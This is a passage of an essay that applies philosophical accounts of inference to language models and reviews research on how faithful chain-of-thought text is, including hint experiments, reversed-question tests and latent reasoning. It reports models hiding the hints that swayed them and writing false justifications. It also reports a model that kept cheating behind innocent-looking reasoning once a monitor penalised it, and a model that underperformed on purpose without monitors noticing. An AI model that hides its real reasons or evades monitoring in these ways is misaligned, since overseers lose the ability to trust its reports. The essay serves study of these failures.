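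The condition also explains why some inferences seem impossible. Fermat's Last Theorem follows from the axioms of arithmetic, but hardly anyone could infer it from them in one step, because people couldn't see the axioms as supporting it without the long proof.

Boghossian has trouble explaining what taking is. It might be a belief that one's other beliefs justify the conclusion, but children can reason and may have no concept of justification. A boy playing hide-and-seek, for example, can reason that his friend would not have left a bicycle against the tree he was hiding behind. Critics call this the over-intellectualisation objection. Taking might instead be the simpler belief that if the premises are true, so is the conclusion. If that belief is a premise, the Tortoise's regress begins. If it only operates in the background, the account still has to explain how a background belief differs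 from one on which the conclusion rests, which is what it was supposed to explain in the first place.

Boghossian prefers to explain inference as following a rule, but he sees a difficulty, which he illustrates with a rule for answering emails immediately. To follow it, a person apparently has to understand the rule, notice that an email has arrived, and conclude that she must reply, which is itself an inference. If every inference requires following a rule, and following a rule requires an inference, nobody could ever begin. He suggests accepting rule-following as something we cannot analyse further. He also concedes that requiring the thinker to take the premises to support the conclusion does not solve the problem of deviant chains, because this taking must itself cause the conclusion in the right way.

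In *Against the Taking Condition*, McHugh and Way (2016) recommend giving up the condition. Suppose a detective infers from fingerprints on a weapon that the butler is guilty, and her belief that the fingerprints support his guilt plays an essential part in the inference. That belief presumably has to be rational too, and she would normally arrive at it by another inference, which would need a taking belief of its own. A weaker requirement, that a reasoner not believe that her premises fail to support her conclusion, is enough to explain why it is odd to say that one will pass a test because a horoscope promised great things, while adding that horoscopes are no evidence of this. Boghossian himself wrote in 2018 that quick inferences like the one about rain seem to involve no taking state.

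McHugh and Way also distinguish representing one thing as supporting another from merely treating it as support. The Dallas program treats its facts as support for "Austin", since it writes that answer only when they match the rule, but none of its expressions represents them as support. A network can treat its Texas pattern as support in the same sense. If taking something to support a conclusion requires representing it as support, neither machine meets that requirement unless someone finds a further state that represents the support and helps cause the answer.

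Boghossian's standard is even harder for machines to meet. He considers only reasoning that a person does consciously and voluntarily, not automatic processes inside her that she isn't aware of. He quotes Philip Pettit's argument that robots cannot reason if they cannot ask themselves whether propositions are consistent and let the answer guide their beliefs. He also holds that reasoning operates on the contents of thoughts and not on symbols, whereas Fodor thought computation could operate only on form. If Boghossian is right, the states of Fodor's machine can cause and support one another without the machine reasoning.

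### An answer that seems right

In *Comments on Boghossian*, Broome (2012) agrees that reasoning is rule-following but thinks dispositions can explain it. Boghossian had objected that a disposition to form a conclusion looks like ordinary causation. Broome replies that someone who follows a rule has a more complex disposition. Asked what nine sixes are, she is disposed both to answer "54" and for this answer to seem right to her. Seeming right, which need not involve a feeling, means that she recognises that she could be wrong, and that the answer would stop seeming right if she checked it and got something else. If she had picked 54 at random, there would be nothing to check.

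Broome's account avoids the over-intellectualisation objection. A child who avoids the lines on the pavement is following a rule, and stepping on a line will seem wrong to him, but he needn't think he has any reason to avoid them. Broome thinks that in belief reasoning, being disposed to draw a conclusion from premises, and to have this seem right, can itself count as implicitly taking the premises to support the conclusion.

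However, if whatever seems right to someone is right, she has no standard to follow. Broome (2016), in *Responses*, answers this objection with the example of a pupil adding a long column of numbers. Her answer seems right to her, but she knows she may have slipped, so she adds the column again, perhaps several times. The answer she would reach most often is right by her own rule, even if one attempt gives a different answer. The rule itself may be mistaken, as it would be if she always took 1000 + 2 to be 1004.

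Broome was writing about people, but his account can also apply to machines. The Dallas program does not satisfy the account because it is not disposed to withdraw an answer after checking a step. Doyle's truth maintenance system comes closer because it withdraws conclusions whose premises fail, but it doesn't check whether the premises supported those conclusions. A program that checked each line of a derivation and deleted the faulty ones would come closer still. A network that classifies an image in one pass cannot check anything.

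If a researcher asks a language model to do the same sum a hundred times, the most frequent answer could be the standard for judging the rest. But Broome also requires each answer to seem right when the model gives it. To meet that requirement, the model would have to be disposed to check its answer, drop it if it finds a mistake, and keep it if the check succeeds. A model that changes its answer whenever someone says "Are you sure?" doesn't meet the requirement, because it is responding to social pressure rather than to the result of a check.

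### Inference or association?

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum allow that people can make inferences without being conscious of them. They cite an experiment in which people read "if p then q" for two and a half seconds and then saw p for a twentieth of a second, too briefly to notice it. This made q more readily available to them. Flashing q instead did not make p more available, so the effect was not simply an association between the words.

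Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum require that the thoughts be sentence-like, that the logical rule be built in, and that no intervening factor be responsible for the transition. The last condition would exclude the climber's nerves. *How LLMs Might Think* cites studies from 2023 and 2024 which suggest that language models do not use variables the way a logical rule does and are only partly systematic. Those studies are too old to settle the matter for current models.

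Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also propose a practical test for telling inferences from associations, based on how they respond to evidence. Someone who learned that bananas are really red, and that she had been the victim of an elaborate prank, would stop inferring that a thing is yellow from its being a banana. Associations don't respond in this way. A person who was sick after eating fish may still feel ill at its smell, even if she knows that somebody had poisoned that one meal. Her association can weaken through extinction, when she repeatedly smells fish without being sick, or through counterconditioning, when the smell comes to accompany something pleasant.

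*How LLMs Might Think* applies this test to language models and concludes that if they think at all, they probably think only by association. It considers four ways of changing what a model does:

- **Training on more text.** A model trained only on "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" will expect "furiously" after "sleep". Training on Wikipedia weakens the link, which is extinction.
- **Training on people's ratings.** Low scores discourage rude replies, which is counterconditioning.
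- **Changing the randomness of the output.** This affects everything the model writes and isn't directed at any particular transition.
- **Talking to it.** Telling a model that Baltimore is not in Texas gives it a reason to stop treating Baltimore as the capital of Texas. But the paper argues that this can't become the model's motivating reason, because the model would have to believe it, its beliefs are in its weights, and conversation doesn't change the weights.

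The last step of the argument is the weakest because it considers only lasting beliefs, although the paper earlier counts passing judgements as thoughts too. A conversation changes a model's activations, and Lindsey and colleagues changed only activations when they replaced Texas with California. A traveller who hears that her train leaves from platform 4, walks there and then forgets the number still went there for that reason. The paper also concedes that when models pick up a new pattern from a few examples in a prompt, this doesn't look much like associative learning.

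*Language and Thought* (2025) takes the opposite view, that once it is clear that language models don't just parrot their training data, little argument is needed to show that they perform inferences. More argument is needed if association can also produce sensible responses to new situations. Cameron Buckner gives the example of lions that normally avoid giraffes because of their kick, but have learned to attack giraffes that are stuck in a sandy riverbed. A lioness recognises a new scene as similar to earlier successes. Buckner counts this as inference and sees no sharp boundary between inference and association. For Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, a judgement of similarity would not be enough for inference.

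### Two networks with a Texas state

Suppose two language models answer "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Both have an internal pattern that responds to Texas, and both switch to "Sacramento" when researchers replace it with the pattern for California. In the first model, the pattern records which state Dallas is in, and later layers look up that state's capital. In the second, the pattern responds to anything Texan, such as rodeos, and training linked it to "Austin" because Texan vocabulary and "Austin" often appeared together. Training linked Californian vocabulary to "Sacramento" in the same way.

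The swap cannot tell these networks apart, because a set of separate cues can give the right capital for every state. The following tests would do better:

| Test | Location network | Cue network |
|---|---|---|
| Swap Texas for California and ask for the state's main time zone | Pacific | No reliable change |
| State in the prompt that Texas has moved its capital to Houston | Houston | Austin |
| Place Dallas in an invented state and name its capital | The invented capital | Austin |
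| Ask for the capital of the country where a Texan restaurant in Lyon is | Paris | Paris, but with a raised probability of Austin |

The second test applies the banana test to capitals. A network could answer "Houston" just by repeating the last city in the prompt, so as a control, researchers should also try a prompt in which Texas considers moving its capital to Houston and decides against it. They should repeat the swap in these new settings too. If the prompt says that Texas has moved its capital, and the researchers then replace the Texas pattern with the California pattern, the location network should answer "Sacramento". Otherwise a correct answer might have come from a path that doesn't involve the Texas pattern.

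Researchers could also test the two networks by training copies of them on thousands of sports reports that mention Texas but never Austin. The cue should weaken, but the location network should still name Austin as the capital, since a game in Houston is not evidence that the capital has moved. However, further training can change many weights at once, so if the location network began to answer "Houston", this might show only that the training had damaged it.

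A network might fail a test even though its answers rest on a reason. It could use the fact that Dallas is in Texas and still adjust poorly when asked to imagine that Texas has a different capital. People who learned the state capitals by rote can also be slow to adjust, though their answers rest on something they know. A network with enough separate cues could also pass any fixed list of tests without relying on such a fact. Researchers can make this less likely by testing new combinations of facts, because passing would then require an enormous number of cues.

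Even perfect test results would not satisfy everyone. They would be good evidence for the general rule that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum require, particularly if the invented states worked as well as the real ones. Broome would also need to know whether the network would withdraw a wrong answer after checking it. Boghossian would say that the tests had not shown that a conscious thinker took Dallas's location to support the answer. No list of tests can rule out every deviant causal chain, because nobody has defined the right kind of causation.

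Real networks may not fit either description. Lindsey and colleagues found two paths from "Dallas" to "Austin" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one through Texas and one direct. If either path would have been enough to produce the answer, "Austin" rested partly on a fact about location and partly on an association, and the question of which was the model's real reason would have no single correct answer.

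## Written chains of thought as reasons

Many of the tests described so far require access to a network's activations. Current language models seem to offer an easier method, because they usually write out their reasoning before they answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, give the example of a model that has to find the perimeter of a right-angled triangle whose shorter sides are 5 cm and 12 cm. It might write:

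1. The perimeter is the sum of all three sides, so I need the third side.
2. By Pythagoras' theorem, its square is 5² + 12² = 169.
3. The third side is therefore 13 cm.
4. The perimeter is 5 + 12 + 13 = 30 cm.

Researchers call such text a chain of thought. Each line states a proposition, and together the lines support the answer, as the lines of the Logic Theorist's proofs supported its theorems. The classical picture of reasons therefore seems to apply to a learned system, although the lines may not be why the system gave its answer. Anna's brother could also give a good argument that the shop was shut, even though that argument wasn't why he believed it.

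### How a model writes and rereads its reasoning

A model writes a chain of thought piece by piece, as it does any other text, and rereads what it has written as it goes. This can extend what it can compute. A single pass through the network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations it can perform in sequence, but once the model has written an intermediate result such as "13", the next pass can start from it. Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, describe the text as a scaffold for further reasoning and cite a theoretical result that models that write intermediate steps can solve a larger class of problems than models of the same kind that answer at once.

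According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, researchers partly discovered and partly devised the technique in 2022, when they found that language models did better on simple logic and mathematics after seeing worked examples or an instruction to think step by step. Since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers have trained "reasoning models" to think step by step unprompted. Kempt and Lavie explain that such training often begins with the model learning to imitate step-by-step solutions written by people. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model writes its own solutions, and the training algorithm makes it more likely to produce the kind that scores well. The score may come from a second model that has learned people's preferences, or from a program that checks the answer or the steps.

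None of these scores measures whether the text describes the computation that led to the answer. A model that writes the four lines about the triangle and answers "30" gets the same reward whether it used those lines or remembered the perimeter of this common triangle from its training data. Pavel Izmailov, who was on Anthropic's original reasoning-model team, told Quanta Magazine he doubted that reinforcement learning gives models any incentive to write faithful chains. Scoring the text itself can make it less faithful. Barez and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which researchers lowered a model's reward whenever a monitor found signs of cheating in its chain of thought. The model learned to write innocent-looking reasoning and kept cheating.

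MYCIN explained a conclusion using the same stored rule that produced it, so the explanation and the rule could not differ. A language model takes its chain of thought as input along with the prompt, but its weights contain a great deal that never appears in the text. Showing that the text helps produce the answer therefore does not show that it states the reasons for it.

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it correctly describes what led to the answer. Barez and colleagues list four requirements for this, which the triangle can illustrate. The line about the third side is causally relevant only if replacing it with its negation would make a difference. The answer must also depend on the reasoning as a whole. It wouldn't if the prompt contained a note wrongly stating that 5 + 12 + 13 = 32 and the model copied "32" from it. The text must be complete, so in that case it would have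 to mention the note. Finally, the reasoning should be sound, but they apply this requirement less strictly because a faithful record of bad reasoning includes its flaws. A chain of thought doesn't have to report every internal computation to be faithful.

### Hints that change the answer

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions, preceded by examples in which the correct answer always had the same letter. Barez and colleagues report that the models often chose that letter, which lowered their accuracy by as much as 36%, and that they never mentioned the pattern in their explanations. When the pattern led them to a wrong answer, they wrote detailed arguments for that answer.

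These models predate the training that produces long chains of thought. In April 2025 Anthropic published a similar test of two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. The researchers slipped hints into the questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A, or invented metadata that included the answer. When a model had used a hint, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned it. Claude's did 25% of the time and R1's 39%. When the prompt stated that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, the figures were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The chains that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

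The researchers also trained Claude on harder mathematics and coding problems, expecting it to rely more on its written reasoning and so to report its reasoning more accurately. Mentions of hints increased at first but levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In a further experiment, they rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to choose these answers in over 99% of cases, but in most test settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. They often wrote arguments for the wrong answer instead.

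Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the hint test on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. In 10,276 of these runs, the model gave one answer without the hint and switched to the hinted wrong answer with it. Another model then judged whether the chain of thought acknowledged relying on the hint. On average 69.7% did, but the rate varied from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size did not predict it. The kind of hint made a large difference too:

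| Hint, if the target is answer C | Chains that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| You chose C when asked this before. | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes it is C. | 53.9% |
| Tags in the question give C as the answer key. | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects C. | 77.7% |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key shows that it is C. | 79.4% |

In Young's test, DeepSeek R1 acknowledged hints 74.8% of the time, nearly twice as often as in Anthropic's. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. The 2025 figures therefore describe two models, given particular hints, under one way of counting, and don't indicate how often reasoning models in general conceal an influence. Young's average would also rise to 82.6% under a second counting method, which first searched for key phrases.

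The hint test can also count faithful chains as unfaithful. Young ran each question once without a hint. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model can answer the same prompt differently across runs, so single runs are poor evidence about faithfulness. If the hint pointed to C, a model that answers B on some runs and C on others might have switched to C anyway. In that case the hint didn't affect the answer, and the chain didn't need to mention it.

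In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a hint had changed a model's answer by asking each question four more times without it. In their main test, the hint was a user's suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential only if the model had adopted it and gave the same answer in at most one of the four repeats. If the model gave that answer at least three times, they counted the suggestion as making no difference. They then checked whether the final response shown to the user, rather than the chain of thought, credited the suggestion. Of eleven leading models, nine credited an influential suggestion in 1% to 31% of cases. GPT-5.5 did so in 55% of cases, but it also credited the user in 23% of cases where the suggestion had made no difference.

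A person who asks a model to confirm a guess needs to know whether the model would have given the same answer without seeing the guess. If so, its agreement is some evidence that the guess is right. Agreement produced only by the user's suggestion adds no evidence.

Information in the chain of thought is often missing from the answer. In a rough keyword count, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of chains but only 28.6% of answers. When Zhou and colleagues trained a model to acknowledge influential suggestions in its reasoning, it learned to do so fairly accurately, but its final answers were still no better than chance at distinguishing the suggestions that had mattered from those that hadn't. Training the final statement directly worked much better. Zhou and colleagues had labelled the training examples by rerunning each question without the suggestion, so the model learned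 to state how it would have answered without it. The model could learn this from regularities in its own behaviour, and they do not claim that it observes its own processing.

### The same answer to opposite questions

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints, which ordinary questions seldom contain. They asked models to compare two things and then asked the reverse. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, answered "no" in 198 of 200 attempts when asked whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. One chain explained that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. The model should then have answered "yes" when asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, but it answered "no" in 126 of 200 attempts. One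 of those chains argued that places on different continents are not south of one another in any meaningful sense. Either argument might seem acceptable on its own, but the second would also make the first question meaningless.

The full test used 4,834 pairs of questions, with ten responses to each question. Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful if the model did much worse on one question than on its reverse, and if its errors matched a general bias towards "yes" or "no" on questions of that type. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o-mini and 0.37% for DeepSeek R1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a short chain of thought, had only two unfaithful pairs, or 0.04%. The same model failed to mention three quarters of the hints in Anthropic's experiment, so one number can't summarize a model's faithfulness.

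Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation, which is that changing the order of a question changes which facts the model recalls, and its chains accurately show how it reasons from those facts. For example, a model might recall different release dates for a film depending on whether the film comes first or second in the question. Its chains would then contradict each other, though each may correctly describe how it reached its answer. But this explanation doesn't fit the river and salt flat example well, because the model correctly placed the river in India and the salt flat in Argentina in both chains. Arcuschin and colleagues also found that probes could partly detect a model's leaning towards "yes" or "no" from its activations before it had written any reasoning.

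Most of these tests look for failures. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how useful explanations are. One model, say, judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. A second model then predicts what the first will say about a slightly different patient, once with the explanation and once without. The score is

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

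If the explanation raises the second model's accuracy from 80% to 85%, it removes a quarter of the errors, and the score is 0.25. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. Mayne and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they used chains of thought instead of explanations written for users.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five of the models that made predictions. In one case, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and explained that one shouldn't actively intervene when the numbers are equal. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve. The principle would justify the first choice, but the second choice suggests that GPT-5.2 hadn't based the first on that principle.

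Researchers who distrust such explanations don't yet have an obviously better way to predict what a model will do. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found many more cases of unfaithful reasoning without planted hints. But when it compared ways of predicting the behaviour of Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, no interpretability tool did better than reading the transcript.

### Does the answer need the words?

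A chain of thought can leave out an important influence and still help produce the answer. To find out whether it helps, researchers change the text. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) describes an early method in which researchers cut the chain off after each sentence and ask the model to answer immediately. If the model already answers "30" after the first line about the triangle, the answer was probably settled before the other lines were written.

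In 2024 Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman replaced the words in the chain of thought with a string of dots. Models that wrote the dots before answering could solve some problems that they could not solve when answering immediately. The dots gave the network more passes in which to compute, but they had no content that could support an answer. Barez and colleagues note that this worked particularly well with dense supervision, or detailed guidance during training. The experiment shows that extra text can help without meaning anything, but it does not show that the words in an ordinary chain of thought help only in this way.

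A year later, the AI researcher Subbarao Kambhampati and his group at Arizona State University tested whether the written steps have to be correct. They trained small models on a formal task, finding routes through mazes, using examples that gave a written record of a search before each solution. Some models learned from correct records and others from records that were wrong or belonged to a different problem. Quanta Magazine reports that replacing the correct records with these did not reduce performance. Even the models trained only on correct records sometimes wrote an invalid one before a correct solution.

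Another 2025 study, by researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, examined the steps that existing reasoning models wrote for mathematics questions. Between 30% and 60% of the steps had minimal causal effect on the answer, and removing half of them barely reduced performance. Weiyan Shi, one of the researchers, told Quanta Magazine that people should be careful when they review chains of thought, because the steps may not be linked to the final output.

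However, removing a step can make it look less important than it was. Barez and colleagues describe evidence that networks often have several routes to one conclusion, and that a second route can produce the same conclusion when researchers block the first. Inspector Clouseau, for example, had two beliefs that each showed the butler was lying, so erasing one would leave his conclusion unchanged even if he had used that one. Barez and colleagues also warn that editing a chain can make a step look more important than it was. The edited chain may be unlike anything the model would write, and the answer may change only because the text is unusual.

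Changing the content of a line is more informative. Suppose a researcher stops the model after the third line about the triangle, replaces "13" with "14" and lets it continue. If it answers "31", it has used the content of the line, which dots could not have supplied. If it answers "30" without comment, it has reached the answer some other way. It might also correct the mistake, which would show that it had processed the line and checked it. Even without intervention, models sometimes reach the right answer despite errors in their written steps. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model might first calculate the third side as 16 cm and then write that it is adding the 13 cm side to the other two. Anyone who followed the text literally would get the wrong perimeter.

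Anthropic pointed out that the questions in its hint experiment were too easy to require a chain of thought, and suggested that harder tasks might force a model to write down its true reasoning. This is plausible when a problem needs more successive steps than one pass through the network can perform. But the range of tasks that require written steps is shrinking. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, quote OpenAI's statement that the set of tasks GPT-6 Astra can complete without any chain of thought is "greatly expanded". *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a rough estimate that Astra, without writing any reasoning, probably succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person between 15 and 40 minutes.

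OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports that Astra controls the content of its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When instructed to evade monitoring in tests, Astra could deliberately underperform without the monitors noticing. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text. Davies and Bearman explain that researchers can look for such messages by rewording a chain while keeping its apparent meaning. If performance drops, the model was relying on the exact wording in a way that a reader couldn't see.

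### Mumbling or reasoning?

Kambhampati thinks the words in a chain of thought are largely incidental. His group's position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning is titled "Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!" He told Quanta Magazine that accurately describing one's reasoning before giving a solution is much harder than guessing the solution, so there is little reason to expect a language model to do it. His working hypothesis is that a model performs "approximate retrieval", something between pattern matching and reasoning. On this view, the text works like the words people mumble to jog their memory. Related words may help, but their relevance matters less than whether they prompt the model to retrieve something useful.

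If Kambhampati is right, the line "The third side is therefore 13 cm" is a cause of the answer in roughly the way that the eighteen-character line was in the badly written program. Its meaning would support the answer, but the answer would not depend on that meaning. The dots and the maze records show that this can happen. They are weaker evidence that it usually does, because those experiments used models specially trained on text that had no useful content to learn from. A model trained on millions of correct solutions has many chances to learn that the number after "the third side is" belongs in the next sum. Kambhampati could reply that someone who mumbles the wrong name also tends to remember the wrong person. The edit from 13 to 14 wouldn't refute him on its own, but if such edits changed the answer correctly in long chains about unfamiliar problems, his hypothesis would become hard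 to distinguish from the claim that the model reasons.

Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, takes the opposite view. He told Quanta Magazine that the OpenAI model that solved a famous open problem in mathematics in May 2026 "is reasoning like a human would". He dismissed earlier results against AI reasoning from researchers at Apple, attributing them to a training quirk that he said models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have. The achievement counts in his favour, because it is hard to see how a model could find a long new proof by retrieving pieces of old ones unless it also kept track of what it had established and what remained to be shown. Everyone the magazine interviewed accepted that findings about small, open models may not apply to the most capable ones.

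Bubeck also said that anyone could look at the chain of thought because OpenAI had released it, but the company released only a summary, which two human experts had rewritten with the help of another model. OpenAI has not made the raw chains of its reasoning models public since 2024, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic have adopted the same policy. Readers can check whether such a summary supports the result, and a correct proof is an excellent reason to believe a theorem whatever process produced it. But readers can't use the summary to find out how the model reached the result.

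Kempt and Lavie defend a position between these two. They accept that language models imitate people thinking aloud and lack common sense and experience of the world, but they argue that imitating reasoning can itself be reasoning. A model that writes steps, tries different paths and corrects its mistakes can produce new information and solve problems. Children also learn to reason by copying others before they understand the principles, and adults use many shortcuts that they couldn't justify. Haugeland's child, who adds 27 and 15 by rote, is really adding. Simulating a storm doesn't produce real rain, but a system that imitates every step of a calculation has performed the calculation.

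However, Kempt and Lavie define reasoning broadly, as the ability to solve problems or produce new information by one's own intellectual capacity, and they allow it to be "purely behavioral". By this definition, a model that wrote dots and then the right answer would seem to reason as well as one that wrote a proof. The definition also doesn't distinguish a conclusion that depends on the written steps from one that merely comes after them. Their case is stronger if they rely on their description of the text as a scaffold, because researchers can test that causal claim.

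Chains of thought bring models closer to Broome's account of reasoning, which requires a reasoner to be disposed to check an answer and withdraw it if the check fails. A reasoning model can write "30", redo the sum, find that it added wrongly and replace the answer. But models also learn to imitate the phrases that go with checking, and Kambhampati cites exclamations such as "aha" as examples of words that need not mean anything. Researchers could test whether a model is really checking by inserting an error in only some runs and seeing whether it changes its answer only when there is an error to correct.

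Barez and colleagues accept that chains of thought are useful for communication and monitoring. A monitor looking for cheating doesn't need a complete account of how the model works, as long as the text sometimes reveals the cheating. But they reject treating the text as an explanation of an answer without further tests. They used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers that mention chains of thought, and it classified 21.7% as relying on the text as an account of the model's internal computation. Among papers about medical AI, the share was 14 out of 35.

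### People who explain themselves wrongly

People also give false accounts of their own reasons, but few would conclude that they have no reasons. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed many such cases. In their best-known experiment, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When asked why, none mentioned its position, and nearly all denied that it could have had any effect. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people in such cases infer a plausible cause for their judgement, such as a finer knit, rather than observing the actual cause. People who are only told about the situation tend to give the same explanations.

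Turpin's experiment closely resembles the one with the shoppers. The position of an answer influenced the models, but their explanations cited the subject matter. For the shoppers, position was a cause of their choice but not a reason for it, since it had no bearing on quality. Some hints in later experiments do provide reasons. For example, a professor's opinion is some evidence about a question in her field, so a model that follows it has a reason for its answer, though not the one it gives.

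Nisbett and Wilson asked people to explain their judgements after making them, whereas a chain of thought comes before the answer. Herbert Simon, whose theory of problem solving relied on recordings of people thinking aloud, argued with Anders Ericsson in 1980 that this difference matters because someone who talks while working on a problem can simply voice what is in short-term memory, but someone who explains it later has to reconstruct it. The connection between words and thinking could be even closer in a language model, because the text serves as a working memory as well as reporting its contents. This gives a reason to trust a chain of thought more than an explanation the model writes afterwards. A chain of thought can still omit things, since the prompt is in the same memory and a hint there can influence the answer without the model mentioning it.

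Unlike the shoppers' explanations, a model's may also add something to an outsider's view. Mayne and colleagues compared each model's explanations with those of other models that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations were better for predicting what it would do next, even when the other models were more capable. They take this to imply that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. Alternatively, a model may explain a decision using the same learned associations it used to make it. It would then describe its own habits more accurately than another model could, without observing the particular process that led to the answer.

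Barez and colleagues give three replies to the objection that it is unfair to demand faithfulness from a machine when people so often misreport their own reasons. First, in important matters, people's accounts have to withstand cross-examination and comparison with documents, but chains of thought often aren't tested this way. Second, training can make a model's stated reasoning diverge from its actual reasoning, and people do not normally undergo such training. Third, researchers are free to inspect a model's activations, whereas inspecting a person's private thoughts would usually be wrong.

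Lindsey and colleagues examined a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku had to multiply the cosine of a large number by 5, and the prompt suggested that the answer was 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and that 5 × 0.8 = 4. In this written reasoning, 0.8 is a premise and 4 is the conclusion, but the attribution graph showed that Claude had started from the suggested 4 and worked back to 0.8. The Logic Theorist also worked backwards from the result to be proved, but it accepted a premise only after matching it with an axiom or a known theorem, whereas Claude had no independent grounds for 0.8.

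## Reasoning steps held as vectors instead of words

A model that writes a chain of thought has to put each step into words before it can build on it. At the end of each pass, its last layer produces a vector, or list of numbers. The model then picks one word, and only that word, not the alternatives, goes into the next pass. Some newer models skip or postpone this choice and carry out several steps without writing them down, which researchers call latent reasoning. Nobody can read these steps as they would read "The third side is therefore 13 cm", and it is unclear whether such steps could still be reasons.

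### Feeding the last vector back in

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, introduced a method called Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". It works as follows:

1. The model reads the question and a marker that begins the wordless stage.
2. Its last layer produces a vector. Instead of choosing a word, the model uses the vector itself as its next input, where the numbers for a word would normally go.
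3. It repeats this a fixed number of times, such as six.
4. A second marker ends the wordless stage, and the model writes its answer.

The model first learns from solutions written out in full. Hao and colleagues then replace the first written step with one or two vectors, then the first two steps, and so on until none are left. The training algorithm scores only the remaining text, so it rewards a vector for helping to predict that text, not for recording the step it replaced.

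The Coconut experiments used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and tested it on school mathematics problems and a set of logic puzzles called ProsQA. Each puzzle gives statements about invented categories, such as "Every grimpus is a rorpus", and the model must work out which of two categories someone belongs to. Many of the statements don't lead to the answer, so the model has to search for a chain of statements that does.

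| What the model learned to do | Logic puzzles | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Write its steps | 77.5% | 42.9% |
| Answer at once | 76.7% | 16.5% |
| Use vectors (Coconut) | 97.0% | 34.1% |
| Answer at once, after the same gradual training | 95.5% | 21.6% |
| Use meaningless filler marks, after the same gradual training | 96.6% | 24.1% |

On the puzzles, vectors scored almost 20 points higher than written steps. But a model that had the same gradual training and used no vectors did nearly as well, so most of the gain came from the training. The mathematics results are better evidence that the vectors themselves help, since Coconut scored about 10 points more than the model with filler marks, though written steps scored higher still. When Hao and colleagues left out the gradual training, Coconut's mathematics score fell to 14.4%, so the model had to learn from written reasoning before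 it could reason well without it.

### Several paths in one vector

One puzzle was about Alex, who belonged to four categories. The model that wrote its steps in words followed a path to a dead end and then made up a rule to get out of it. Coconut solved the same puzzle after two vectors. To find out what the vectors contained, Hao and colleagues ended the wordless stage early and measured how likely the model was to name each category next. After one vector, the most likely was "lempus", with a probability of only 0.33. After two, it was "rorpus", at 0.87, which follows from "grimpus", another of Alex's categories. Hao and colleagues compare this to breadth-first search, which extends every open path by one step before extending any of them further.

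The following puzzle illustrates how a vector could do this. Mia is in the chess club, the choir and the rowing club. Everyone in the chess club gets a newsletter, everyone in the choir owns a songbook, and everyone in the rowing club has a key to the boathouse. Everyone with a key has signed a safety form. Has Mia signed the safety form or paid the deposit for the hall?

Suppose the vector has one number for each item, and each step moves every number along to whatever follows from that item:

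| Step | Numbers above zero |
|---|---|
| 1 | chess club 0.4, choir 0.3, rowing club 0.3 |
| 2 | newsletter 0.4, songbook 0.3, boathouse key 0.3 |
| 3 | safety form 0.3 |

Nothing follows from the newsletter or the songbook, so those paths disappear at step 3. The form's number is 0.3 and the deposit's is 0, so the answer is the form. A single layer of weights can move all three numbers at once. A model that had to write down its most likely first step would have chosen the chess club and got stuck at the newsletter.

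It is hard to say which premise the vector at step 1 represents. It could mean that Mia is in all three clubs, which is true, but that wouldn't explain why the numbers differ, since her memberships are equally certain. It could mean that one of the three clubs leads to the answer, but that is a claim about the search, like an entry on the Logic Theorist's list of subproblems, and is not a reason to think that Mia signed anything. Or the 0.4 could be an estimate that the chess club is the most promising place to look, which would be a reason to try it first but not a reason for the answer.

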